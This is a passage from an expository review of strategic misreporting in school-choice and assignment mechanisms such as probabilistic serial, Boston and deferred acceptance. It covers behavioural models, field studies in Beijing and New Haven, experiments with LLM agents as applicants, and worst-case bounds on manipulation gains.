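Its prediction for PS is even further off. In the first case above, person 1 reports truthfully at level 0 and submits a, b, c at every higher level, since persons 2 and 3 have no reason to misreport. In the second case, person 1 reports truthfully at every level. With Zhang's distribution of levels, 86% of people in person 1's position would misreport when it helps them and none would when it doesn't. Hugh-Jones and colleagues found nearly the reverse. If level-0 people choose at random instead, the model predicts some useless misreports, all from level-0 people, but it still predicts far more misreporting in the first case (71%) than in the second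 (11%).

How a model describes level 0 matters in other games too. Chui and colleagues showed participants a series of two-player games, each only once, and compared how well different models predicted their choices. The best model was a cognitive hierarchy in which higher-level people make logit errors and level-0 people follow a mixture of simple rules, such as looking for the highest possible payoff or avoiding the lowest. Nash equilibrium did worst. Most of the improvement came from the description of level 0 rather than the choice of strategic model.

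Under PS, a person who looks only at the highest possible payoff would be indifferent between the rankings b, a, c and b, c, a, because either could get her b for certain. This rule would produce some harmless misreports without strategic thinking, but nobody has tested this mixture of rules on rankings.

### Sincere and sophisticated players

In 2008, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez proposed a simpler model, with only two types of students, to study who gains and who loses under the Boston mechanism. Sincere students always report truthfully. Sophisticated students know who is sincere and play an equilibrium among themselves.

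The equilibrium outcomes are the matchings that are stable under altered priorities. A sincere student keeps her priority at a school only if it is her true favourite. At every other school, she drops behind all the sophisticated students and any sincere student who ranks that school higher than she does.

Suppose that only Bob is sincere. He has top priority at Y but ranks it second, so he loses it to Charlie, who ranks it first. The two sophisticated students, Alex and Charlie, get their favourites, X and Y, and Bob gets Z, his third choice. Under DA, Bob and Charlie would have got their second choices and Alex his third. If only Alex were sincere, the outcome would be the same as under DA, so sincerity doesn't always hurt a student.

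Pathak and Sönmez proved that sophisticated students do at least as well under Boston as under DA if they coordinate on the equilibrium that is best for them. A sincere student may gain or lose, since she can also take places from other sincere students. Becoming sophisticated never hurts her and never helps the other sophisticated students. This could explain why the leader of a well-informed parents' group in Boston asked the city to keep the Boston mechanism. Zhang showed that their model is a special case of level-k in which everyone is either at level 0 or at a very high level with accurate beliefs.

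These results depend on strict priorities. Real schools often put hundreds of applicants in the same priority class and break ties by lottery. In that setting, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, found that many students of each type can prefer either mechanism, and that some groups may even benefit from being sincere if others know that they are. Suppose two students value school A at 1 and school B at 0.6. If both rank A first, each has an even chance of getting it, and the loser gets nothing. Either could secure B by ranking it first. If the first student is known to always rank A first, the second does better to rank B first, since a certain 0.6 beats an even chance of 1, and the sincere student is then sure to get A.

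The evidence for two types comes mainly from Boston. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) found that some parents paid close attention to how many places each school had. But nearly 20% of families listed two oversubscribed schools as their first and second choices, and 27% of those families got no place from the mechanism. Their second choice was probably wasted, although a family that wanted only those two schools might have listed them knowingly.

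The division into sincere and sophisticated people is too rigid to describe individuals. Featherstone and Niederle assigned the Top and Average roles at random, so both groups should have contained about the same share of sincere people. Yet truth-telling was common among the Top students and almost absent among the Average students. Most people seem to have been sincere when the manipulation was hard and sophisticated when it was easy.

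The model also can't explain misreports that don't help the person making them, because sincere people never misreport and sophisticated people have no reason to under DA. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) argues that loss-averse students give up places even under DA. If so, a strategy-proof mechanism still leaves them at some disadvantage.

### Beliefs that ignore what others know

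Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed cursed equilibrium in 2005, partly to explain why the winners of some auctions overpay. A cursed person correctly predicts how often others take each action but neglects how those actions depend on the others' private information. In an auction, for example, a cursed bidder knows how often others bid low but overlooks that they may have bid low because they saw bad news about the item. A parameter χ measures the neglect, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

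This makes no difference to person 1, because her lottery under PS depends on what the others report, not why they report it. A cursed person would predict the frequency of each report correctly and so choose the same ranking as anyone else.

The bias can matter when priorities are private, for instance when schools admit by test scores. Say that a student under Boston has one rival for school A, who is equally likely to have a higher or a lower score than she does. The rival ranks A first only if his score is higher. Her true chance at A is therefore 1/2, since whenever he competes, he wins. If she is fully cursed, she thinks that he competes half the time and beats her in half of those cases, which would make her chance 3/4. In general,

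perceived chance at A = 1/2 + χ/4

If A is worth 1 to her, and she could secure a school worth 0.6 by ranking it first but would otherwise get nothing, she should rank the safe school first, but she ranks A first if χ is above 0.4. So cursed beliefs can explain a missed gain. They can also make her needlessly cautious if the rivals who apply to A tend to be weak. They can't explain a misreport under DA when a student knows what each school is worth to her, because reporting truthfully is then best whatever she believes about the others. The experiments of Chen and Sönmez and of Featherstone and Niederle paid fixed amounts for each school, so nobody could learn a school's value from other people's rankings.

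Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2018), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, surveyed families in a school choice system that rewarded strategic reporting. The families' beliefs about their chances of admission were inaccurate but predicted their choices. Some rankings that look like random errors may therefore be sensible responses to mistaken beliefs.

### Which of them explains both facts?

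| Model | Missed gains | Useless misreports under PS or Boston | Misreports under DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit response | Yes, if the gain is small | Yes, if they cost little | Yes, if they cost little |
| Level-k, truthful level 0 | Yes, from people who take too few steps | Only from people who misjudge the others | No |
| Sincere and sophisticated | Yes, from the sincere | No | No |
| Cursed beliefs | Only if others have relevant private information | Only if others have relevant private information | No |

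Without a further assumption about beliefs, only the logit model predicts both facts as well as misreporting under DA. It also fits the finding that most misreports in the Israeli and Australian matches had no effect. Adding logit errors to the other models, as Chui and colleagues did with the cognitive hierarchy, could give them the same advantage.

Two results suggest that payoffs alone don't explain what people report. Schmelzer's participants misreported far more under TTC than under RSD. The two mechanisms give the same lotteries, so the logit model predicts the same behaviour under both if precision and beliefs about others are the same. Guillen and Veszteg's reversed version of DA only relabelled the payoffs, but participants chose best responses much less often. The model could fit either result after the fact with a lower precision, but that wouldn't explain why precision should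 depend on how a rule works.

The third is the experiment with parents. With seven schools there are 5,040 possible rankings, so if logit errors were large enough to produce the frequent heavy losses under the Rank-Minimizing mechanism, hardly anyone would report truthfully. About a quarter of parents did, and Freer and colleagues found no significant difference in that share across three mechanisms with quite different incentives. Parents seem to have been drawn to a few rankings, such as the true one and the one that avoids a popular school. A model needs to give these rankings extra weight regardless of their payoffs.

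People respond to incentives to some extent. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), nearly all school choice experiments have found less truth-telling under Boston than under DA. But most of these models predict that difference, so we can't use it to choose between them.

A single report cannot distinguish the models either. A Top student who ranks truthfully may be sincere, may have stopped after one step of reasoning, may expect the Average students to leave Silver free, or may have made a small logit error. Experimenters could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Raising the reward for the best report without changing which report is best should reduce logit errors but not affect what sincere students report. Telling participants what the others have submitted should help those whose beliefs were wrong. If a participant knows the other reports and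 has a lot to lose but still submits a harmful ranking, she has probably misunderstood the mechanism, and none of the four models predicts which ranking she will choose.

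## Do people manipulate better in real life, with practice or with help?

Families choosing schools have more at stake than laboratory subjects, and many cities keep the same rule for years. Families under manipulable rules respond to incentives, but field studies in Beijing and New Haven suggest that they often misjudge their chances and that many misreport when they shouldn't. Practice and advice help some people, especially when the practice or advice shows them what others want.

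### Recovering true preferences from submitted lists

An experimenter sets the payoffs, but a researcher in the field usually sees only the lists that families submitted. According to *Allocating Students to Schools*, Nikhil Agarwal and Paulo Somaini developed the now-dominant method for inferring preferences from these lists. They treat each possible list as a lottery that gives the family some chance at each school. If the family chose the best lottery, its choice reveals something about how much it values the schools.

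Suppose a researcher knows what persons 2 and 3 reported in the three-person PS example, but not person 1's utilities. If person 1 reports a, b, c and this is her best response, her utilities must satisfy 4a ≥ 3b + c. The researcher can't tell whether she prefers a or b, but knows that she doesn't prefer b by much. Data on many people in different positions narrow the possibilities. But if a is worth 0.6 to her, b is worth 1 and c is worth nothing, and she reported a, b, c by mistake, the researcher would wrongly conclude that a is worth at least 0.75.

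This method can't measure how well people manipulate, because it assumes that everyone captures the whole available gain. Agarwal and Somaini applied it to Cambridge, Massachusetts, which uses a variant of the Boston mechanism. Kapor and colleagues explain that Agarwal and Somaini's main estimates assume that families were fully rational and judged their chances correctly. Agarwal and Somaini also have direct evidence of manipulation, which needs a weaker assumption. Cambridge gives priority to families who live near a school, and the evidence assumes that families just inside and just outside the boundary have similar tastes. Families adjusted their rankings to make use of their priority, which shows that they responded to the incentive but not that they responded optimally.

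Caterina Calsamiglia, Chao Fu and Maia Güell relaxed the assumption in their work on the Boston mechanism in Barcelona by allowing some families to be informed and sophisticated and others to follow a simple rule. A family that tries to manipulate but gets it wrong doesn't fit either type well.

Researchers can also survey people about what they want. Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon did this for the course draft at Harvard Business School, where a computer picks one course at a time for each student from the student's submitted list. A student can gain by ranking a popular course above a favourite that few others want, as in the picking sequences that Bouveret and Lang studied. Budish and Cantillon compared the submitted lists with the survey answers and found that students manipulated and that this reduced welfare significantly, although the draft still did better than RSD would have.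 The welfare loss doesn't show that individual students manipulated badly, because a misreport can help the student who makes it while harming others more.

### Too much caution in Beijing

Yinghua He (2012), in *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing*, studied 914 students who could apply to four middle schools in 1999. The schools prioritized applicants only by lottery, so a student's chance at a school depended only on where she ranked it and what others had submitted. School 1 had the best exam results of the 28 schools in the district, and School 4 had the worst. The table compares students' actual chances with parents' estimates from a 2002 survey.

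| School | Places | Chance if ranked first | Parents' average estimate | Chance if ranked second | Parents' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 27% | 44% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 227 | 51% | 67% | 0% | 51% |
| 3 | 310 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 65% |
| 4 | 360 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 76% |

Schools 1 and 2 filled up in the first round, so ranking either of them second was useless, though parents thought that it gave them a reasonable chance. A parent who liked the schools in numerical order should have put School 1 or School 2 first and School 3 second. If u1, u2 and u3 are her utilities for the first three schools, School 1 was the better first choice when

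0.27(u1 − u3) > 0.51(u2 − u3)

This holds if School 2's advantage over School 3 is less than about 53% of School 1's advantage over School 3. Measured by average exam scores, it was 28%. But parents also care about things like distance, so we can't tell from the chances alone who was too cautious.

Yinghua He therefore estimated how much parents valued each school, using data on distance, exam results and family background. The method allows parents to be wrong about their chances of admission, as long as they understand that moving a school up the list never makes admission to it less likely. A parent who understands this would never put the worst school first, for example, so the lists provide some information about preferences even when parents misjudge their chances. This assumption is much weaker than perfect manipulation, but it still rules out the most confused reports, which do occur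 in experiments.

The estimates suggest that parents were too cautious. Given what the others did, 55% of the 914 students should have ranked School 1 first, but only 25% did. School 2 came first on 47% of lists and should have come first on 7%. About a fifth of the students didn't apply at all. The largest gap was for the list 1, 3, 2, 4, which 35% should have submitted but only 5% did. For someone who prefers the schools in numerical order, this is the "skipping the middle" strategy that most Top students missed in Featherstone and Niederle's experiment. Some families preferred School 3 to School 2, so not everyone who should have submitted this list needed to misreport.

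Parents' stated beliefs don't explain their caution very well. They overestimated their chance at School 1, which should have made them bolder. But the survey asked parents only about the schools they said they had chosen, so the estimate for School 1 as a first choice probably comes from parents who were optimistic about getting in.

Each of these best responses assumes that the other families' rankings stay the same. School 1 offered an opportunity because other parents avoided it. If 55% of the students had ranked it first, about 500 would have competed for its 63 places, and their chance would have fallen from 27% to about 13%. School 2 would then have had far more places than first-choice applicants, so many of the same families should have switched to it.

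Most families had little to gain from misreporting. Telling the truth was a best response with a probability of 77% on average, and always doing so would have lost a family 2.9% of its best-response utility on average and 17% at most. The average loss is equivalent to living 11% farther from school. We can't infer what share of the gain parents captured, because these figures compare the best response with the truth, not with the lists that parents submitted. But they suggest that fewer than a quarter of the families had a reason to misreport. Of 517 applicants whose parents later named School 1 as the best school, only 186 had ranked it first, which is a large gap even though the best school isn't always a family's favourite.

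Parents who said they had paid more attention to the uncertainty did not strategize better. They were more likely to submit the most overused list, which put School 2 first and School 3 second. Richer and better-educated parents were slightly less overcautious, but He found no evidence that they were better strategists. They had better alternatives outside the system and so had less to lose by taking a risk, which meant that submitting their true ranking was more often a best response.

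### Misplaced strategy in New Haven

Kapor and colleagues interviewed 417 families in New Haven, Connecticut, in 2015 and 2017, soon after the families applied to high schools. The district used the Boston mechanism in 2017 and a very similar one in 2015. The interviewers asked parents which school they would choose if they were guaranteed a place, and compared the answers with the applications.

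Among those who applied, 32% listed another school ahead of their favourite. This can make sense if the favourite is hard to get into, but in 48% of these cases the school they listed first was harder to get into than their favourite. These families, 16% of applicants, seem to have given up a better chance at a school they liked more. Some may have misremembered what they wanted at the time, since only 72% of applicants correctly recalled which school they had listed first.

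The misreports also distorted the district's picture of demand. Engineering & Science was the favourite of 10.5% of students but was listed first on 21.6% of applications. Co-op Arts was the favourite of 19.2% of students but was listed first on 10.9% of applications.

Families acted more consistently with their own preferences and beliefs than these mistakes suggest. To measure how strongly families preferred their favourite school, Kapor and colleagues asked whether they would give up a certain place at their second choice for a lottery between their favourite and the neighbourhood school. Among those who refused every lottery, 39% had listed a school other than their favourite first, compared with 24% of those who would have accepted at least one. Among families with the same actual chances of admission, the most optimistic quarter were 17 percentage points more likely to list their favourite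 first than the least optimistic quarter. Actual chances made no difference once beliefs were held constant.

So the main problem was that families had mistaken beliefs. Their estimates of admission chances were off by 37 percentage points on average, and fewer of them described key features of the mechanism correctly than would have by guessing at random. Like the parents in Beijing, they underestimated how much a school's position on their list mattered. In 2017, no student in the district got a place at a third or fourth choice.

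Kapor and colleagues simulated an equilibrium in which every family knew its chances of admission. Average welfare rose by as much as if each trip to school were 4.5 miles shorter. This is a different quantity from the 2.9% in Beijing, because it starts from the applications families actually made and lets everyone change at once. Switching to DA, with everyone reporting truthfully, produced a gain equivalent to 3.9 miles. But when the researchers assumed that families already had correct beliefs and were playing an equilibrium, they estimated that the same switch would cause a loss equivalent to 1.8 miles, so assuming that people manipulate well can reverse the recommendation to a school district.

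### Learning from rounds, neighbours and websites

Families can get little practice with a rule even when it lasts for decades. New Haven has had a central application system since at least 1997, but a family applies to high school only once for each child. Participants in experiments can get much more practice. In Featherstone and Niederle's experiment, practice helped the Average students find their simple manipulation, but most Top students still missed theirs after 15 rounds.

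Repetition was more useful in cake-cutting experiments by Maria Kyropoulou, Josué Ortega and Erel Segal-Halevi. Participants learned their opponents' preferences by playing against them repeatedly. They then reported less truthfully and got better shares, and there was less envy.

Dividing a cake shows why it is valuable to know what the other person wants. In the simplest method, one person cuts and the other chooses. Suppose the cake is half vanilla and half chocolate, and the cutter likes both equally. If she cuts two pieces she values equally, she gets 50% of the cake's value whatever the other person wants. If she knows that he wants only chocolate, she can offer him just over half of the chocolate and keep everything else, which is worth almost 75% to her. But if he actually wants vanilla, he will take the larger piece, leaving her with little more than 25%.

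Parents can also learn from each other. The parents' group in Boston that wanted to keep the old mechanism advised its members on how to rank schools. One tip, reported in *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), was to rank first an undersubscribed school they liked, or to rank a popular school first and a less popular one second as a safe choice. This good advice would have kept Beijing parents from wasting their second choice on School 2 and would have helped the Top students, but only some families heard it. Thomas Payzant, the superintendent of Boston's schools, argued that the mechanism favoured families with the time, resources and knowledge to do the research, and in 2005 the city replaced it with DA.

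A district can try to spread the knowledge more evenly. In another laboratory experiment on the Boston mechanism, Christian Basteck and Marco Mantovani showed participants information about past applications. The information narrowed the gap between people with above-average and below-average reasoning scores, but may have left the weakest reasoners further behind. In New Haven, the district published the number of seats and the number of applicants from the previous year, but families who used the district's information had no more accurate beliefs than other families. To estimate its chance of admission from those numbers, a family also has to understand how the mechanism treats first and second choices.

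A website can calculate applicants' admission chances for them. In *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues found that live feedback on these chances helps applicants search for schools more effectively, even under strategy-proof mechanisms. Under those mechanisms, families don't need to know their chances to rank the schools they have found, but they may stop looking too early if they are overconfident. Under the Boston mechanism, the same feedback would also help them manipulate.

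### Leaving the ranking to a language model

Families could also let software choose the ranking. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested agents built on the large language models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five agents applying for five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences and priorities. They ran each combination of model, mechanism, set of preferences and setting (jobs, high schools or nurseries) 100 times. For DA and EADA, they reused the instructions from Cerrone and her co-authors' experiment with people.

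In two markets that both experiments used, the agents told the truth in 95% of cases under DA and 87% under EADA, compared with about 55% and 70% for people. Unlike people, the agents were more truthful under DA, the strategy-proof mechanism. The agents also told the truth at least 99% of the time under RSD, but they misreported far more often under the Boston mechanism.

The agents may have been recalling what economists have written rather than understanding the incentives, since some named mechanisms and their dominant strategies (those that are best whatever the others do) without prompting. But recall alone doesn't explain the results for TTC, which is also strategy-proof and which economists have written a great deal about. Gemini's agents were usually truthful in only 70% to 90% of cases there, less often than under EADA. Agents were also about 4 percentage points less truthful when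 the market was about jobs than when it was about schools or nurseries, although the incentives were the same.

The 87% truth-telling rate under EADA doesn't show that the agents were unable to manipulate it. Hoshino and colleagues say that in these markets a particular agent can gain by misreporting. If the other four can't, the truth-telling rate would be 80% when that agent manipulates perfectly and the others report honestly. To judge how well the agents manipulated, we need to know who misreported and what they gained.

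In a further analysis, Hoshino and colleagues found that misreports often coincided with a better place under Boston and a worse one under EADA. This resembles the pattern among people, but the analysis used a market in which everyone was honest as its comparison, so an agent that makes a pointless misreport can look successful if a rival's misreport happens to free up a place. Freer and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of parents by changing one report at a time.

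The agents' honesty also depends on the model and the instructions. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, chose four older models because they still made mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Under DA with four schools, the models put between 1% and 8% of the pairs of schools in the wrong order, averaging 4.2%. Four schools make only six pairs, so a ranking with one wrong pair has an error of 17%. If every false ranking had just one wrong pair, about a quarter of the rankings were false.

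A short statement that a rejection only sends a student to her next choice reduced the models' average error to 0.2%. Prompts to plan through the rounds of DA or to think about the other participants made their choices worse overall. In Gonczarowski and colleagues' experiment, a good explanation improved people's understanding more than their behaviour. For the models, an explanation may improve behaviour more than understanding. In auctions, where Zhu and colleagues examined the models' written plans, a similar statement improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans repeated the reason in the statement.

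The auctions also suggest that models apply strategies from other situations, as people seem to. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. GPT-4o's plan was to bid less than that in 68% of cases. The rate was almost the same, 66%, in auctions where the winner pays their own bid and bidding below the item's value makes sense.

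Neither experiment had an agent look for the most profitable ranking or advise a person, and there seems to be no published test of either. A test could start with the three-person PS example. The agent would first be told what persons 2 and 3 will report, and then would have to predict their reports itself. The first task should be easy for an agent that can run code, since it can try all six rankings, or all 120 if there are five items. Predicting the other reports is harder, but a rough prediction is sometimes enough. In Beijing, for example, a good adviser would mainly have needed to know that Schools 1 and 2 would fill up in the first round.

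## What does the evidence imply for worst-case bounds?

Wang and colleagues prove that a single person who misreports under PS can gain at most half of her truthful utility, a ratio of 3/2. This bound assumes that she is perfectly rational and has complete information about the others' reports. They argue that if either condition fails, her power to manipulate is "much smaller" than the bound. As evidence that people fall short of these conditions, they cite the NP-hardness proof, the experiment by Hugh-Jones and colleagues, and the survey by Halpern and colleagues. They conclude that people have limited incentive and ability to manipulate, and that PS is approximately strategy-proof in practice, even in small markets.

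This argument starts with a claim about what a person could gain, which leads to a claim about what she will do, and then to a claim about whether the mechanism is safe to use. The evidence supports the first claim much better than the other two.

### A cap that holds for everyone

An upper bound on what a person can gain from their best response also applies to every other report, because no report does better than the best response. The bound holds whether the person reasons one step ahead, follows a neighbour's tip or lets software choose, and it holds whatever other people report, even if they make mistakes. This follows from the definition of a best response, so it doesn't depend on experimental evidence.

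Evidence about people matters for the further claim that real gains are *much* smaller than 50%. People's lack of information supports that claim well, since person 1 in the three-person example has nothing to gain by misreporting if she considers all combinations of the others' rankings equally likely. People's limited ability to calculate supports the claim less well, because the simple searches that Mennle and colleagues simulated usually came close to the optimum. Such a search works even in the example that approaches the bound of 3/2, where a person needs to know little more than that almost nobody else wants her favourite item. So it is too strong to claim that the gain becomes much smaller whether we drop the assumption of full information or the assumption of unlimited ability to calculate.

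The simulations are a better reason to expect small gains. The average gain of 2% to 6% is for a manipulator who knows every ranking and responds optimally, so a less capable one would gain less in the same markets.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that people might report truthfully if the gain from misreporting is small and collecting information takes effort. But this only makes sense for people who know the gain is small, and many participants don't. DA has an incentive ratio of exactly 1, so nobody can gain by misreporting. Yet only 26% of the parents in Freer and colleagues' experiment reported truthfully under it, even though 88% of all participants had passed comprehension quizzes. If people misreport this often when they can't gain anything, we can't expect them to be truthful just because the gain is 5% instead of 50%.

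People can also share the work of finding a manipulation. One student may not want to spend an afternoon working out PS by hand for a gain of 4%, but one programmer could build a calculator for the whole university.

### Losses have no such cap

The incentive ratio compares the truth with the best report, so it doesn't measure the harm from bad reports. Suppose person 2 ranks the items a, b, c and person 3 ranks them b, a, c. If person 1 truthfully reports b, a, c, she gets a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of a, which together are worth 0.65 to her. If she puts c first because nobody else seems to want it, she gets c for certain, which is worth nothing to her.

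Mistakes can hurt other people too. Suppose there are two students and two rooms, and each student wants a different room and has no use for the other. If both are honest, each gets the room they want. If one mistakenly puts the other's favourite first, PS gives both a half chance of each room. The honest student loses half her utility, although neither student could have gained by misreporting.

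A failed manipulation can do more harm than a successful one. In the original three-person example, person 3 ranks the items a, c, b and has an even chance of a or c when everyone is honest. Person 1's best response, a, b, c, leaves person 3 with a 1/3 chance of a and a 2/3 chance of c. If she mistakenly swaps the last two items and reports a, c, b, person 3 still has a 1/3 chance of a, but now also has a 1/6 chance of b, his last choice. Both are worse off than if she had manipulated correctly.

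A designer therefore needs to measure the harm to others as well as the manipulator's gain. Bouveret and Lang studied one such measure, the "price of manipulation", for two people who take turns picking items. It is the largest loss of total welfare that one strategic person can cause. In their twelve-item example, person A's best manipulation gets her item 5 instead of item 9, which is four places higher on her ranking. Person B gets item 9 instead of item 5, which is six places lower on his. If every place is worth the same to both, the manipulation reduces their total welfare.

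### Fair and efficient only on paper

The main reasons to choose PS are its efficiency and fairness. When people report truthfully, PS is envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's lottery to their own. But the mechanism uses only the submitted rankings, so it guarantees efficiency and envy-freeness only with respect to those rankings. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to care about incentives.

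In the three-person example, person 1's best response raises her utility by 7%. She now has a 1/3 chance of a but prefers b to a, while person 2 has a 1/2 chance of b but prefers a to b. Both would be better off if she traded her 1/3 chance of a for a 1/3 chance of b from him, so the lottery is no longer efficient according to their true rankings.

This equilibrium under PS can even be worse for all three people than honest reporting under RSD, the mechanism PS was meant to improve on. Person 1 gets an expected utility of 0.83 when everyone is honest under RSD, compared with 0.80 from her best response under PS. Person 3 has a 1/2 chance of getting his favourite under RSD, but only 1/3 under PS. Person 2 is also better off under RSD if c is worthless to him and b is worth less than half as much to him as a.

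Ekici and Kesten examined this problem in general in *An equilibrium analysis of the probabilistic serial mechanism* (2016). In one of their examples, five people compete for two items, here called rooms A and B, and anyone who misses out gets nothing. Persons 1 and 2 prefer B to A, persons 3 and 4 prefer A to B, and person 5 wants only A. Person 1 values B at 15 and A at 14. The others value their favourite far more than anything else.

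| | Everyone honest | Person 1 puts A first |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5/12 chance of B | 1/4 chance of A, 3/16 chance of B |
| Person 2 | 5/12 chance of B | 7/16 chance of B |
| Persons 3 and 4, each | 1/3 chance of A, 1/12 chance of B | 1/4 chance of A, 3/16 chance of B |
| Person 5 | 1/3 chance of A | 1/4 chance of A |

Person 1 raises her expected utility from 6.25 to 6.3125, a gain of 1%. Persons 3, 4 and 5 each lose a quarter of their chance of the room they care about. The assignment is no longer efficient, because persons 1 and 3 would now both like to trade chances. It is also unfair, because person 1 envies person 2, who has the same total chance of getting a room but only ever gets the better one. With these utilities, every equilibrium leads to this outcome. Ekici and Kesten call for caution in using PS in small assignment problems, and the example shows that a small incentive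 ratio doesn't resolve their concern.

Pointless misreports can also cause envy. If all three people in the earlier example rank the items b, a, c but person 1 puts a first to avoid competition, she gets a 2/3 chance of a. The others each get a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of a, so she envies both of them. However, under PS, a misreport that doesn't change a person's own lottery doesn't change anyone else's either, a property called non-bossiness. A designer can therefore ignore such misreports when estimating the harm.

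### How bad can an equilibrium be?

These examples show that equilibrium can spoil efficiency without showing how much welfare people could lose in larger markets. Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2015), in *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms*, studied the worst case using the price of anarchy:

price of anarchy = largest value, over all utilities, of (total utility of the best allocation ÷ total utility in the worst equilibrium)

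When each person's utilities are scaled to add up to 1 and there are n people and n items, the price of anarchy of PS grows in proportion to √n. RSD has the same growth rate, and no mechanism has a slower one.

Part of their proof concerns what happens if a person puts some item first on her list. The item might run out sooner, but it would still last at least a quarter as long as it does in equilibrium, so she could secure a share equal to a quarter of that equilibrium time. Since nobody in equilibrium can do better by changing her report, her equilibrium utility must be at least the value of that share.

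Much of the possible loss can occur even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose 100 people compete for 100 items, and ten of the items are each the favourite of ten people. In each group of ten, one enthusiast values the favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other nine value every item at about 0.01. Total utility would be about 10.9 if the enthusiasts got their favourites. Under honest reporting, PS gives each enthusiast only a one-in-ten chance of that, so total utility is about 1.9. Asking people how much they value each item wouldn't reliably fix this, because the others could claim to be enthusiasts too.

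*The Price of Anarchy of the Asymmetric One-Sided Allocation Problem* (2023) extends the analysis to people who want several items. With n people and m items, the loss under PS then grows no faster than √n × log m.

Equilibrium under PS is therefore no worse than under RSD in this rough sense, though mechanisms with the same growth rate can still differ a lot in a market of twenty people. The welfare guarantee also assumes that people respond well to each other, so we can't rely on it while arguing that manipulation is harmless because people are bad at it.

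Honest people have some protection even without that assumption. Christodoulou and colleagues show that truthful reporting under PS always does at least as well as a lottery that gives each person an equal chance of every item. With n people, a person's top k items can't all run out before time k/n, so she has at least a k/n chance of getting one of them. The Boston mechanism offers no such protection. Suppose there are no priorities, and two of three people put b first while the third puts a first. If one of the two honestly ranks the items b, a, c, she has only a 1/2 chance of getting one of her top two, while PS guarantees her at least 2/3.

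### Many manipulators and a small average

The 3/2 theorem holds the other reports fixed, but in practice several people may misreport at once. Each of them might gain less than 50% from her own misreport while honest participants lose much more from the combined effect. The guaranteed equal chance limits how much an honest person can lose, but with 20 people and 20 items, it gives her only a 5% chance of her favourite.

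Better software wouldn't necessarily make students' reports settle. Wang and colleagues note that best responses under PS can cycle. An equilibrium always exists, but computing one is intractable in general. If every student used software that responded to the latest rankings, its advice might keep changing until the deadline.

We also can't tell from the average gain who gains. An average of 4% could mean that everyone can gain 4%, or that 8% of people can gain 50% and the rest nothing. In the three-person example, person 1's small average gain comes from just a few of the possible combinations of rankings. A designer who cares about fairness should ask whether the same well-informed people keep finding these opportunities.

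### An illustration with 100 students

Suppose that a university uses PS to assign rooms to 100 students in groups of 20, and that an honest report is worth 100 points to every student.

| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Most that any student can get by misreporting | 150 points | Proved |
| Average value of the best response | 104 points | Simulated by Wang and colleagues, who found 102 to 106 |
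| Students who misreport | 26 | Measured by Chen and Sönmez, but under RSD |
| Students who find the best response | 6 | Assumed |
| Students whose misreport changes nothing | 10 | Assumed |
| Students who lose 15 points each | 10 | Assumed |

If the available gain is the same for everyone, the six successful students gain 24 points in total and the ten unsuccessful ones lose 150. The average student ends with 98.7 points, so the group's net gain is about −32% of the available gain. One student's 15-point loss cancels the gains of nearly four students who found the best response.

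Suppose instead that eight students could each gain 50 points and the others could gain nothing. The average available gain is still 4 points. If the six successful students are among those eight, they gain 300 points in total, the average rises to 101.5, and the group captures 37.5% of the available gain. The group therefore gains in this case and loses in the earlier one, even though the ceiling, the simulated average and the number of successful manipulators are the same.

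These totals measure each misreport separately, assuming everyone else reports honestly. When 26 students misreport at once, their effects interact, and honest students may also gain or lose. The result depends most on the assumed figures, which neither the theorem nor the simulation can provide.

### Using the three kinds of evidence together

A designer can use a bound to rule out mechanisms, such as Boston, under which one person might gain a very large amount. The designer should check that the theorem's conditions hold, in particular that there are at least as many people as items and that students can't easily coordinate.

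A simulation should use the actual numbers of rooms and realistic preferences. Most of the profitable manipulations may disappear when 300 students choose among 12 types of room with 25 rooms of each, but they may remain when people choose among 20 unique offices. The simulation should show the largest gains and who gets them, as well as the average gain. It should also include common mistakes, such as moving a popular favourite down the list, and measure how much they harm the people who make them and everyone else.

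An experiment with known payments can show which mistakes are common. The designer can then run the simulation again with the rankings people submitted, and use their true preferences to measure efficiency and envy.

The experiment can also test different ways of explaining the mechanism to participants. If participants lose more from mistakes than they could gain from manipulation, a clearer explanation may help more than a lower incentive ratio. One version could tell participants that most of them would gain nothing by misreporting, if the local simulation shows this. People who have little to gain from misreporting are more likely to report truthfully if they know how small the gain is.

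### Should a designer insist on strategy-proofness?

The main argument for strategy-proofness is that it protects people who lack the time, knowledge or confidence to strategize. It also removes the advantage that well-informed families have under the Boston mechanism and lets a school district truthfully give every family the same advice. Under a manipulable mechanism, the right advice depends on what other people do, and it may stop working once everyone follows it.

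*Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* (Hermstrüwer, 2019) compared the effects of advice under DA and the Boston mechanism in a laboratory experiment. Telling participants which application strategy was best for them increased truth-telling under DA and reduced the number of assignments that violated priorities. Under Boston, it didn't make participants more likely to play their equilibrium strategies. This supports the case for strategy-proofness, because the advice worked under DA, where it was simplest. It also suggests that advice doesn't necessarily turn ordinary participants into skilled manipulators.

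One reply is that strategy-proofness protects people from being outsmarted but not from their own mistakes. Freer and colleagues conclude that DA protected parents because no misreport could help and most misreports didn't change the parent's placement. Strategy-proofness accounts only for the first reason. RSD is strategy-proof too, but in the example with two students and two rooms, the same mistake has the same effect under RSD as under PS. Strategy-proof mechanisms can also differ in how often people make mistakes, as Schmelzer found when comparing RSD with TTC.

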